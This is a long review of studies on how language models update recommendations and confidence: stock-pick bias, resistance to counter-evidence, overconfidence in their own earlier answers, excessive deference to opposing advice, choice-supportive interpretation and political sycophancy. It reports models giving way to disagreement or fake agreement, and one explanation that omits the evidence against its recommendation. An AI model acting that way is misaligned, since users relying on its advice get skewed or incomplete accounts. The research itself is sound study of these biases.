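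Neither stock experiment included a prompt without arguments, which would have been the most direct way to observe an initial preference. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest substitute, because it studied ordinary requests for advice. The researchers wrote 16,200 requests that varied the user's budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and similar details. They gave each request to seven models five times, which produced 567,000 samples. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Of the seven, Lee and colleagues also tested only DeepSeek-V3.

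The models repeatedly recommended the same few companies. Microsoft was among the three largest allocations for every model, and Apple was among the two largest for six of the seven. Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of its stock allocation into Apple. Zhi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o included Microsoft in about 83% of its stock recommendations. An index fund that weights companies by market value also puts the most money into the largest ones, but far less than a third of it into Apple.

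The study's main measure is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when a model recommends every product equally often and approaches 1 when nearly all recommendations go to one product among many. If a model named ten products in 100 recommendations, one of them 91 times and the others once each, the index would be 0.81. The index for the money put into stocks averaged 0.95 across the seven models.

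That number is of limited use because the index counts only products that the model named at least once. A model that split all its recommendations evenly between Apple and Microsoft would score 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different stocks and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, so a higher index for one of them wouldn't mean that its users held less varied portfolios. The percentages of recommendations that went to particular companies are easier to interpret, and they point to a strong preference for a few famous names.

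Even so, naming Apple first is different from judging whether a given stock is worth buying. A model could recommend Apple to every user and still show no preference between buying and selling Halliburton.

### Opposing arguments alone and in a mixture

After finding an initial preference, Lee and colleagues gave the models new prompts in which the counter-evidence always outnumbered the supporting evidence. These prompts didn't mention the earlier decisions, so a model that kept its recommendation can't have done so to stay consistent with its earlier answers, as a chatbot in a long conversation might.

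Adding supporting evidence to the counter-evidence lowered flip rates from nearly 100%. The drop was largest for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, especially when the number of arguments on each side was close, such as two for the preference and three against. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped more often, but still less often than Lee and colleagues thought they should, given that most of the evidence opposed the preference.

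In one published case, the model had preferred to buy Halliburton, an oil services company. The prompt gave it one reason to expect a 5% rise and two to expect a 5% fall. The model mentioned "some pressures" in one division, but recommended buying because better margins put the company's value 5% above its current price. Its explanation left out the 5% fall.

One-sided and mixed evidence differ partly in the size of the fall they predict. Three sell arguments alone add up to a predicted fall of 15%, and adding two buy arguments reduces it to 5%. The buy arguments therefore weaken the case for selling as well as giving the model evidence for its position. To isolate the effect of the supporting evidence, an experimenter would have to compare prompts with the same net prediction, such as one sell argument alone and three sell arguments with two buy arguments.

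A model that simply added up the predictions would still sell in both cases, whereas these models often bought. But the arguments are invented valuations and forecasts from unnamed insiders, and the prompt doesn't require a model to believe them all equally or to ignore what it already knew about the company.

The link between a strong initial preference and a low flip rate is plausible, but it is based on six models that don't fit it perfectly. Lee and colleagues name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as adaptable, yet Mistral Small had a weaker initial preference than Gemini in every size group.

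Some of the correlation is also built into the measure. A model that splits almost evenly between buying and selling on balanced evidence would "flip" nearly half the time if it saw the same prompt again, even without new counter-evidence. DeepSeek-V3, which bought 83 to 94% of the time, would flip perhaps one time in ten. Flip rates under counter-evidence therefore reflect these different baselines as well as any difference in how the models respond to arguments.

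### Larger predicted losses

In the third test, Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of momentum and contrarian arguments but made the ones opposing the model's preferred style stronger. Those that matched its preference still predicted a 5% move, while the opposing ones predicted 6, 8, 10 or 15%.

Flip rates rose gradually as the opposing prediction grew. Even at 15% against 5%, most models flipped less than 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped much more often than the others.

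Gemini also had the weakest preference between the two styles. If a flip means siding with the less favoured style, Gemini was already doing that nearly half the time when both predictions were 5%. The increase from that rate would be a fairer measure of responsiveness than the final rate.

GPT-4.1 was one of the two adaptable models when choosing whether to buy companies of different sizes and sectors, where it leaned only slightly. On investment style, it had a clear contrarian lean and flipped much less readily than Gemini. This suggests that a model's stubbornness varies from question to question, depending on how strongly it leans.

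It's less obvious that a prediction of 15% should count three times as much as one of 5%. Large moves are rarer than small ones, so a careful reader may trust a forecast of a large move less. A model that discounted the larger prediction somewhat would flip less often than simple addition implies. But the discount would have to be very large to cancel a threefold difference, so it probably explains only some of the resistance to flipping.

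### The probabilities behind the answers

Because flip rates miss changes in confidence, Lee and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that two of the models assigned to "buy" and "sell". They chose DeepSeek-V3 for its strong preferences and GPT-4.1 for its weak ones, and measured each model's uncertainty as entropy:

H = −P(buy) log₂ P(buy) − P(sell) log₂ P(sell)

Entropy is 1 when the two options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. A model that assigns a 95% probability to buying has an entropy of about 0.29, and one that assigns 60% has an entropy of about 0.97.

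When the evidence was balanced, DeepSeek-V3 had very low entropy, meaning it was very certain, and GPT-4.1 had high entropy. When counter-evidence dominated, GPT-4.1 was the more certain of the two. DeepSeek-V3 had become much less certain, while GPT-4.1 had become more certain, presumably of the side with more arguments.

So the opposing arguments pulled DeepSeek-V3's probabilities a long way towards even odds, but often not far enough to change its answer. Lee and colleagues compare this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. A simpler description is that a strong lean towards buying and a majority of reasons to sell roughly cancelled out, as they would in the calculation for the analyst whose 80% fell to 67%.

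The entropy result for DeepSeek-V3 counts against entrenchment in the strong sense, in which mixed evidence hardens a preference, because the model became less certain. Entropy doesn't show direction, since 70% for buying and 70% for selling give the same value, but the low flip rates make it unlikely that DeepSeek-V3 had moved firmly to the other side. The comparison covers only two models, chosen because they were extremes.

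### Newer models and reasoning models

Park and colleagues also varied the mixture, from four sell arguments and no buy arguments to the reverse, and fitted a curve to each model's scores:

score = tanh(k(x − δ))

Here x is the balance of the evidence, k is how steeply the score responds to it, and δ is the balance at which the model buys and sells equally often. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The fitted curve accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation in every model.

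If x runs from −1 for all sell arguments to 1 for all buy arguments, the curves imply the following shares of buy recommendations.

| Model | 4 sell, 0 buy | 3 sell, 1 buy | 2 sell, 2 buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 36% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5% | 19% | 53% |
| Mistral Small | 2% | 12% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-12B | under 1% | 6% | 49% |

The two models that lean towards buying reproduce the 2025 pattern. They nearly always sell when all four arguments favor selling, but they buy about a third of the time when one of the four is replaced with a buy argument. This increase is the steep middle of a smooth curve rather than a sudden jump at the first buy argument.

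The models started from different positions, but their slopes show that those with a strong lean responded to changes in the evidence about as much as the one without. Llama 4 Scout's slope was 2.08 and Qwen3-8B's was 1.81, while Mistral Small, which had no lean, was between them at 1.90.

That looks like an ordinary prior, because the same curve can be written as

ln(odds of buying) = −2kδ + 2kx

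which has the form of the Bayesian formula once one takes logarithms. The first term is a starting lean and the second is the evidence. For Qwen3-8B, the first term corresponds to odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of buying.

Every prompt contained four arguments, so a model that gave extra weight to arguments it agreed with could produce the same curve. Suppose one model starts with log odds of 1 in favour of buying, and each argument moves it by 1. With one buy and three sell arguments, it ends at 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. A second model starts at 0 but counts each buy argument as 1.25 and each sell argument as 0.75, so it ends at 1.25 − 2.25 = −1. The two models give the same result for all five mixtures of four arguments, although only the second has a confirmation bias.

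A prompt with no arguments would distinguish the two models, since only the first would still lean towards buying. Balanced prompts of different lengths would also distinguish them. With three arguments on each side, the first model would stay at 1 and the second would rise to 1.5.

Lee and colleagues warned that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, might simply count the arguments on each side and choose the side with more. A high flip rate would then show that the model could count, not that it was open to revising its position.

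In other settings, reasoning does help models weight evidence by its amount. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave three Qwen models records of coin tosses and estimated how many observations the models treated each record as equivalent to. For a record of 64 tosses, the estimate was 17 to 30 when the models answered directly and 58 to 67 after reasoning. Reasoning had less effect when the models were told only how often the coin came up heads, which they treated as equivalent to only 3 to 9 observations.

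DeepSeek-R1-14B, the only reasoning model that Park and colleagues tested, had the gentlest slope of the five models, meaning its decisions shifted most gradually as the balance of buy and sell arguments changed. It didn't simply count arguments, since a model that did would always sell when sell arguments outnumbered buy arguments, and its curve would look like a step. In a published trace about Exxon Mobil, it described the positive and negative points as balanced, then favoured buying because strong earnings might outweigh temporary operating problems.

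DeepSeek-R1-14B's overall lean was small, at 0.095, but reasoning may not be the cause, because Gemma-4-12B and Mistral Small leaned even less without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1-14B is also a small model by 2026 standards, so larger reasoning models could well behave more like the ones that counted tosses accurately.

### Recommendations in live markets

Studies of live stock recommendations are more realistic than experiments with invented arguments, but researchers can't control the evidence. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026.

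When all three models made a recommendation on the same stock, they nearly always all recommended buying it. They did so in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% when the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month. The period included an autumn sell-off in which the index lost almost a fifth of its value.

The models agreed somewhat less than these figures suggest, because Zhang counted only "buy" and "sell" as calls and left out "hold". Sells made up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's, so many of DeepSeek's sells must have come on days when at least one of the other two made no call.

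Asking several models does little to protect against a bias they share. On days when all three models made a call, the correlation between their errors was 0.96. By Zhang's calculation, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three equally accurate models with independent errors.

None of this shows that the models resisted evidence. Most shares in the sample may have been worth buying, and unanimous buy calls were right somewhat more often than the stocks rose overall. A falling market isn't clearly evidence against buying either, since a contrarian would see it as a reason to buy. But the live record does show that the lean towards buying doesn't come only from the 2025 prompts.

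Despite these leanings, models change their recommendations fairly easily, sometimes because of details that have no bearing on the investment. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models on pairs of short cases that differed only in an irrelevant detail. Changing the analyst's credentials reversed 22.6% of investment decisions, and changing the wording reversed 20.4%. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) found that models judged the same financial information differently depending on whether it was worded positively or negatively. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models followed 10% to 60% of fake analyst ratings, depending on the model.

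Information about a user's preferences can affect a model's answers more than the user's objections do. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested models as agents on financial tasks. When the user disputed a correct answer, performance dropped only slightly or modestly. When the prompt included information about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong answer, most models failed.

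## Advice that contradicts the model's own earlier answer

In the stock experiment, models were never shown their earlier recommendations, but a chatbot's first answer normally stays in its context when someone disagrees with it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this by showing models their first answer in some trials and hiding it in others. Models were much less likely to change an answer they were shown. But opposing advice lowered the models' confidence far more than it should have.

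Kumaran and colleagues published a later version of this preprint in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*. It has the same two main findings. The preprint's detailed figures mostly concern Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that Google released in 2025.

### How the experiment worked

Each trial began with a question about the latitude of a city, such as Ban Pa Sak, and two options, in this case 16.8 and 25.3. The researchers made the wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%, aiming for the model to be right about three quarters of the time. They then told the model that another language model, trained on the same data, had also answered. They gave this adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and its answer, which they replaced with "xx" in a third of the trials so that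 the model got no advice. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree at any level of accuracy.

The researchers also varied whether the model could see its first answer. In half the trials the answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx" too. This made 36 combinations, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The hidden version wouldn't work on people, because they would remember their first answer.

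To measure confidence, the researchers used the model's raw scores for the two answer tokens:

confidence in a = exp(x_a / τ) / [exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ)]

Here x_a and x_b are the raw scores, and a τ above 1 makes the result less extreme. On 40,000 separate questions, a τ of 3.3 brought Gemma's confidence closest to the share of answers it got right. This turns a raw probability of 99% into a confidence of about 80%. The researchers tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later switched.

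### What changes when the first answer is visible

When advice contradicted its earlier answer, Gemma changed the answer in 39.2% of trials if the answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden. Across all trials, two thirds of which had supporting advice or none, the rates were 13.1% and 32.5%. With its answer visible, Gemma changed it only in trials with opposing advice.

In the hidden trials, the model can't see its earlier answer, so it answers the question again and the researchers compare the two answers. A different second answer is only loosely a change of mind. Some differences come from the randomness in how models pick words, or from the new wording of the prompt. The trials with a hidden answer and no advice measure this background rate, which was roughly 12% for Gemma, based on the published averages. For GPT-4o it was 35.2%, but only 0.7% when the first answer was visible.

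The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, a harder version of the task, with the two latitudes closer together. The table shows how often each model switched after opposing advice.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% |

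GPT-4o is the exception. Showing it its earlier answer almost eliminated changes when there was no advice, but made little difference when an adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's strong reaction to opposing advice, which pushed its switching rate close to the maximum whether or not it could see its earlier answer. A fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, couldn't use the advice, and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

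Seeing its earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence. When Gemma received no advice, its average confidence the second time was almost exactly what it should have been if the answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible. This increase is choice-supportive bias, because Gemma had just produced the answer from the same knowledge, so seeing it gave the model no new information about the city.

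### How far the advice should have moved the model

The Bayesian calculation is simple when the adviser's accuracy is stated. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if the model were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7. The odds fall to about 1.7 to 1, so the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 63%.

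When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants. In the example, the correct drop under Bayes' rule is about 17 points. A drop 2.58 times as large, about 43 points, takes the model's confidence in its answer from 80% to 37% and makes it switch. The adviser would have to be about 87% accurate to justify that drop.

Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only slightly too far, by 1.095 times the correct amount. In the same example, confidence should rise from 80% to about 90%, but it would rise to about 91%.

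The 100% limit on confidence could explain part of the gap between these two ratios, but Gemma still seems to have given too much weight to opposing advice in particular. If it had also treated the 70% adviser as 87% accurate when the adviser agreed, its confidence would have risen to about 97%. That is 1.6 times the correct rise, well above the observed ratio.

This comparison with Bayes' rule is more informative than the researchers' other test of the same point, which directly compares the sizes of the falls and rises in confidence. Even an ideal reasoner that starts out confident would show larger falls, because its confidence has more room to fall than to rise. In the example, Bayes' rule gives a fall of 17 points and a rise of 10.

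The size of Gemma's drops in confidence also didn't vary with its initial confidence in the way it should have. Opposing advice that is 80% accurate should lower a model's confidence from 80% to 50%, but from 99% only to 96%. The ideal drop is largest at middling levels of confidence and shrinks towards certainty.

The same comparison gave similar ratios for two other models. Gemma 3 27B moved 3.40 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and 1.26 times as far after supporting advice. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 2.44 after opposing advice and 1.08 after supporting advice. The next table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

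| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| None | Visible | 21.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Supporting | Hidden | 5.1 | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Supporting | Visible | 9.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Opposing | Visible | 8.6 | 0.7 | −25.0 |

GPT-4o lost about 15 points when it was simply asked a second time, without any advice. The opposing advice therefore probably explains only part of its 31-point shortfall, and the ratio of 2.44 may be too high for the same reason. Gemma 3 12B did not have this loss, so its figures are the most reliable.

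The last row is closest to an ordinary chat, where a model can see its answer and someone disagrees. Gemma 3 27B's average confidence there was within a point of the ideal, but only because two errors cancelled out. Seeing its answer made it too confident, and the opposing advice lowered its confidence too much. When the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer, Gemma 3 12B's confidence had still moved twice as far as it should have. GPT-4o's errors didn't cancel, and its confidence ended up 25 points too low.

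All these figures depend on a calculation of the ideal that assumes the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's own, although the researchers told the model that both had trained on the same data. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the adviser 70%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right 56% of the time, and the model would be right in 63% of their disagreements. If they shared mistakes, so that both were right 65% of the time, the model would be right in 75% of their disagreements. Shared mistakes would therefore make Gemma's large drops harder to defend when the adviser is the weaker of the two, but would justify a larger drop when the adviser is the stronger.

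### The confidence at which a model stops switching

For each level of advice there should be a confidence above which a model keeps its answer. If p is the model's confidence and a is the adviser's accuracy, the odds on the first answer after opposing advice are

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − a) / a]

These odds are below even exactly when p is less than a. An ideal reasoner would therefore switch when its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy and keep its answer when its confidence was higher.

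In trials with a hidden first answer, Kumaran and colleagues looked for Gemma's threshold, the initial confidence at which it switched answers half the time. They used 10,000 questions per condition. An S-shaped curve fitted the relation between initial confidence and switching much better than a straight line. The threshold was 0.77 for advice of 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%, whereas the ideal thresholds are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Above 70% accuracy, Gemma switched nearly every time, so the researchers couldn't measure a threshold.

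The result for the adviser with 50% accuracy is probably the study's clearest evidence of overweighting. On a question with two options, such an adviser is no better than chance, and the researchers told the model so. Even so, Gemma switched its answer more than half the time when its confidence was below 0.77.

The researchers also emphasise that switching stops suddenly, and call the drops cliff-like. An ideal reasoner would also show a sudden drop, so only the location of the thresholds is suspicious. The drops are also less sudden than "cliff-like" suggests. The slopes ranged from −11.8 to −18.5, and with a slope of −15 the switching rate falls from about 82% to 18% over 20 points of confidence. If the fitted curves start from a maximum of 100%, Gemma would still switch about a third of the time at full confidence when a 70% adviser disagreed. Gemma had much room to keep its answer only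 when the advice was nearly worthless.

### Why seeing the answer makes a model keep it

The model still reads the question when its earlier answer is visible, so simple copying doesn't explain that answer's effect. The researchers tested this with an easier task, picking the even number out of two two-digit numbers, which the model always got right. In some trials they replaced its correct answer in the conversation with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time.

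This rules out blind copying, but the earlier text could still influence the model less strongly. The model kept the planted answer in about a quarter of trials on a question it never got wrong on its own, though some of those trials also included advice. The influence could be stronger on a latitude question that the model finds hard, because it has less knowledge to set against the earlier text.

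Models may also favour anything written in the prompt over what they have to recall from training. Gemma would then tend to keep a visible answer because its own knowledge of latitudes is only in its parameters. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the model could look up every answer. It got 76.0% right, about the same as with real cities. It still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible, in 17.2% of trials compared with 33.2% when it was not. Most of the original effect remained, but the preprint is inconsistent about whether it shrank. The main text reports no significant difference, while a figure caption describes the effect as significantly smaller.

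In the most informative control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy, and changed nothing else. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so showing the answer no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Gemma gave weight to its own answer when it was repeated back, but none to an answer from a separate model of similar size. A careful reasoner would do nearly the opposite. The other model's answer is some evidence, even if its accuracy is uncertain, because that model might know something different, whereas repeating Gemma's own answer adds no evidence.

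Kumaran and colleagues interpret the effect as a drive for self-consistency and compare it to findings about people. In a 2007 experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, people first judged the general direction in which a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were strongly biased towards the first judgement. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind. These experiments don't show whether anything similar happens inside a language model.

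### How much a label of ownership matters in other models

Newer studies confirm that a model becomes more confident in an answer when it appears to be the model's own, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They tested all four options for each question, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen.

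Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn than when it was in the user's message, by 18 percentage points when the model gave a percentage and 27 points when it chose from phrases such as "very high". Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one is correct. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message and between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked.

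GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with differences of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. For Llama 3.1 70B they were only 2 to 3 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

Higher confidence in an answer does not necessarily make a model less likely to correct a mistake in it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, used prompts that differed only in the line about who had written an answer. Across 40 model versions, answers labelled as the model's own scored about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale than answers labelled as another model's. But the 34 versions tested on wrong answers corrected every one under both labels. On a separate set of reasoning questions with more room for error, 18 versions were about equally accurate whether a wrong answer was labelled as their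 own or as another model's. They were 1.4 percentage points less accurate when it was labelled as their own than when it had no named author.

That effect is tiny compared with Gemma's drop from 85.0% to 39.2%. Satla and Nagaraj suggest that strong evidence in the task may override a model's preference for its own answer. A model can rework a logic puzzle and find the mistake, but it has little to check its answer against when it is unsure of a town's latitude. If they are right, the effect should be strongest on questions where the model is unsure, though nobody has yet varied the difficulty and the label together.

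These studies also measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues took it from token probabilities, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mostly asked the models to state it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide in a separate request whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models answering without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and generally predicted the decision about as well as they predicted correctness.

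In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, stated confidence was also better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct. The extra confidence a model reports in an answer because it is its own may therefore mainly reflect a readiness to stand by it. Kumaran found signs of this inside Gemma 4 31B. A simple classifier could predict very accurately whether the model would stand by its answer, using internal activity from just after it answered and before the researchers asked it to decide. The same method was much worse at predicting whether the answer was correct.

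### Why the researchers reject confirmation bias

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models did not show confirmation bias under these conditions. Gemma gave opposing advice far too much weight and agreeing advice about the right amount, whereas confirmation bias would have favoured the agreeing advice. The overconfidence came from seeing the model's own earlier answer, and appeared even when there was no advice to weigh. However, the preprint sometimes uses "confirmation bias" for this effect of seeing the answer.

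The conclusion is well supported when Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, but less so when it was visible. When the answer was visible, Gemma was usually more than 90% confident after supporting advice, which left little room to detect any extra weight on that advice. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether models show confirmation bias in other settings. Mixed evidence is one untested setting, because Gemma had only one adviser at a time.

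The researchers conjecture that training with human feedback leads models to give so much weight to opposing advice. Developers often use this kind of training, in which people rate different answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like answers that defer to them, the model may learn to give way whenever someone disagrees. The researchers suggest testing this by running the experiment on models trained without human feedback, but they didn't do so.

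Sycophancy alone wouldn't explain the results, according to the paper. It usually makes a model give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, but here the models gave too much weight only to disagreement. It also wouldn't explain why Gemma held on to its earlier answer more firmly when that answer was visible. And the advice came from another language model, not from the user.

The pattern extended beyond questions about latitudes. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice, and whether it could see its first answer. The statistical model fit clearly better when supporting and opposing advice had separate weights. The same statistical model closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on school mathematics problems. Both sets were multiple-choice, so these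 results don't show how Gemma would respond to an objection in free conversation.

### Agents that favour the options they chose

The advice in these experiments had a clear direction and a stated accuracy, which left nothing to interpret. Most evidence is vaguer. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how models interpret information that could count either way, and found that they read it in favour of what they had chosen.

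In the main experiment, one copy of a model chose between two job candidates, each with three good traits, three bad ones and three neutral ones. Another copy, given the decision, then explained what the neutral traits meant. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 for unfavourable to 5 for favourable. The researchers ran this 50 times for each of 19 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, shuffling which candidate had which traits.

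Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and every model described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. The same pattern appeared in four other kinds of decision, including healthcare and public policy. The 284 people who did the task averaged 2.11 for their chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a wider gap than many of the models showed.

The model may have preferred its chosen candidate because that candidate was better, rather than because of a bias towards its own choice. The candidates had equal numbers of good and bad traits, but some traits matter more than others. Someone with good reasons to think a candidate is strong may also read a neutral trait generously. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to assign some of the choices at random.

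Changing the wording comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership. When Zhuang and colleagues changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you", the average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one. This resembles the control in which the effect in Gemma disappeared when the answer was another model's. But they report significance tests only for the gap between candidates within each wording, not for the increase in that gap.

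They also adapted a memory experiment from research on people. Seventeen models chose between pairs of options with ten features each, and then had to say which option each feature belonged to. The full descriptions were still in the conversation, so a model could have looked up every answer. Most models still placed good features more accurately when those features belonged to the option the model had chosen. Larger models generally showed less of this bias than smaller ones in the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

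The GPT models also attributed bad features more accurately when those features belonged to the option they had chosen. That doesn't make the choice look better, so it seems more like a tendency to attribute everything to the option the model had picked.

The neutral traits are a better test of confirmation bias than the latitude questions, because a model can interpret vague information to fit its choice but can't do that with "the other model answered a". Similarly, the students in the capital punishment experiment moved back towards their own side only once they had a study's methods to interpret. Kumaran and colleagues may therefore be right that models give clear opposition too much weight, and Zhuang and colleagues may also be right that models interpret ambiguous information in favour of a choice they have already made.

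## One-sided arguments on contested questions

Language models usually lean one way on political questions, but a single argument against that lean often changes the answer. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, measured these changes on 62 political propositions and attributed them to sycophancy. Other researchers have since replaced the arguments with irrelevant ones or presented the same argument in different ways. Their results suggest that both the content of an argument and its presentation affect the model's answer.

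### One argument on a political proposition

Kaur took the propositions from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each proposition, and Kaur checked them by hand. The four models, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2, Mistral and Cohere's Command-R, answered "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". Kaur converted these answers to numbers from −2 to 2. Each score is an average over ten runs with differently worded prompts.

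In the one-turn version, the argument came in the same prompt as the proposition. In the two-turn version, the model answered first and received the argument in the next message. The table shows how far the scores moved, on average, from the model's answer without an argument.

| Model | For, one turn | Against, one turn | For, two turns | Against, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
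| Llama 3.2 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.43 |

The largest shifts came after a refuting argument in the second turn, averaging 1.44 points per proposition for Llama and 1.43 for Mistral. These figures count movement away from the argument as well as towards it. Kaur also published each model's average score, which fell by only 0.33 for Llama (from −0.29 to −0.62) and 0.24 for Mistral after these arguments, because much of the movement cancelled out. Nearly 40% of Llama's movement must therefore have been away from the argument.

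The other two models followed the refuting arguments more closely, although their shifts look smaller in the table. DeepSeek-R1's average fell by 0.92 and Command-R's by 0.71, which is most of each model's total shift. In the one-turn version, Llama's average rose from −0.31 to 0.07 after arguments against the propositions.

The wording of the second message may explain some of the movement in the wrong direction. It introduced the argument as one for or against the proposition but didn't repeat the question. A reply of "agree" could therefore have referred to the argument, but the scoring would have counted it as agreement with the proposition. Kaur also didn't test neutral text in place of an argument, so ordinary variation between answers accounts for an unknown part of the shifts.

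The models barely changed their positions on some propositions, especially whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, whether "our race" has many superior qualities, and whether anyone can feel naturally homosexual. They changed their positions readily on whether charity is better than social security for helping the disadvantaged, and on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation.

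Kaur attributes rigidity on sensitive subjects to safety training, in which developers teach a model to reject harmful content. This explanation fits the propositions about race and homosexuality, but not the one about misleading businesses. Few people dispute that claim, so a strong prior is a simpler explanation. Charity and punishment are ordinary political disputes, and a model has probably read good arguments for both sides.

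Kaur also tested whether stronger arguments move models further, using a collection of 30,497 quality-rated arguments on 71 debatable propositions. According to the abstract, the effect grows with argument strength. But the paper includes no correlation or other number for this, and its discussion of the test covers only the direction of the shifts.

### Several arguments for one side

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested five open models on 30 questions about history, politics and religion, giving them three to seven arguments at once. Each of the 132 arguments was a single sentence. One question was whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Eastern and Western churches, was a good religious event. One argument in favour was that it allowed distinct Christian traditions to develop.

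The arguments appeared before the main question, either as a plain paragraph or as a fake conversation in which the user put each argument to the model and the model replied "I agree". The table shows the share of questions that each model answered with "I agree". In the last column, the arguments in the fake conversation came from a question in a different subject area.

| Model | No arguments | Plain paragraph | Fake agreement | Fake agreement, unrelated arguments |
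|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 40% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 47% | 43% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 17% | 30% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 57% | 17% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 10% | 40% | 17% |

After the fake agreements, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, agreed on 17 questions, up from one. Across all the models and formats, however, most opinions stayed negative or neutral. Questions with more arguments didn't consistently produce more agreement, although this is a weak test because the questions differed.

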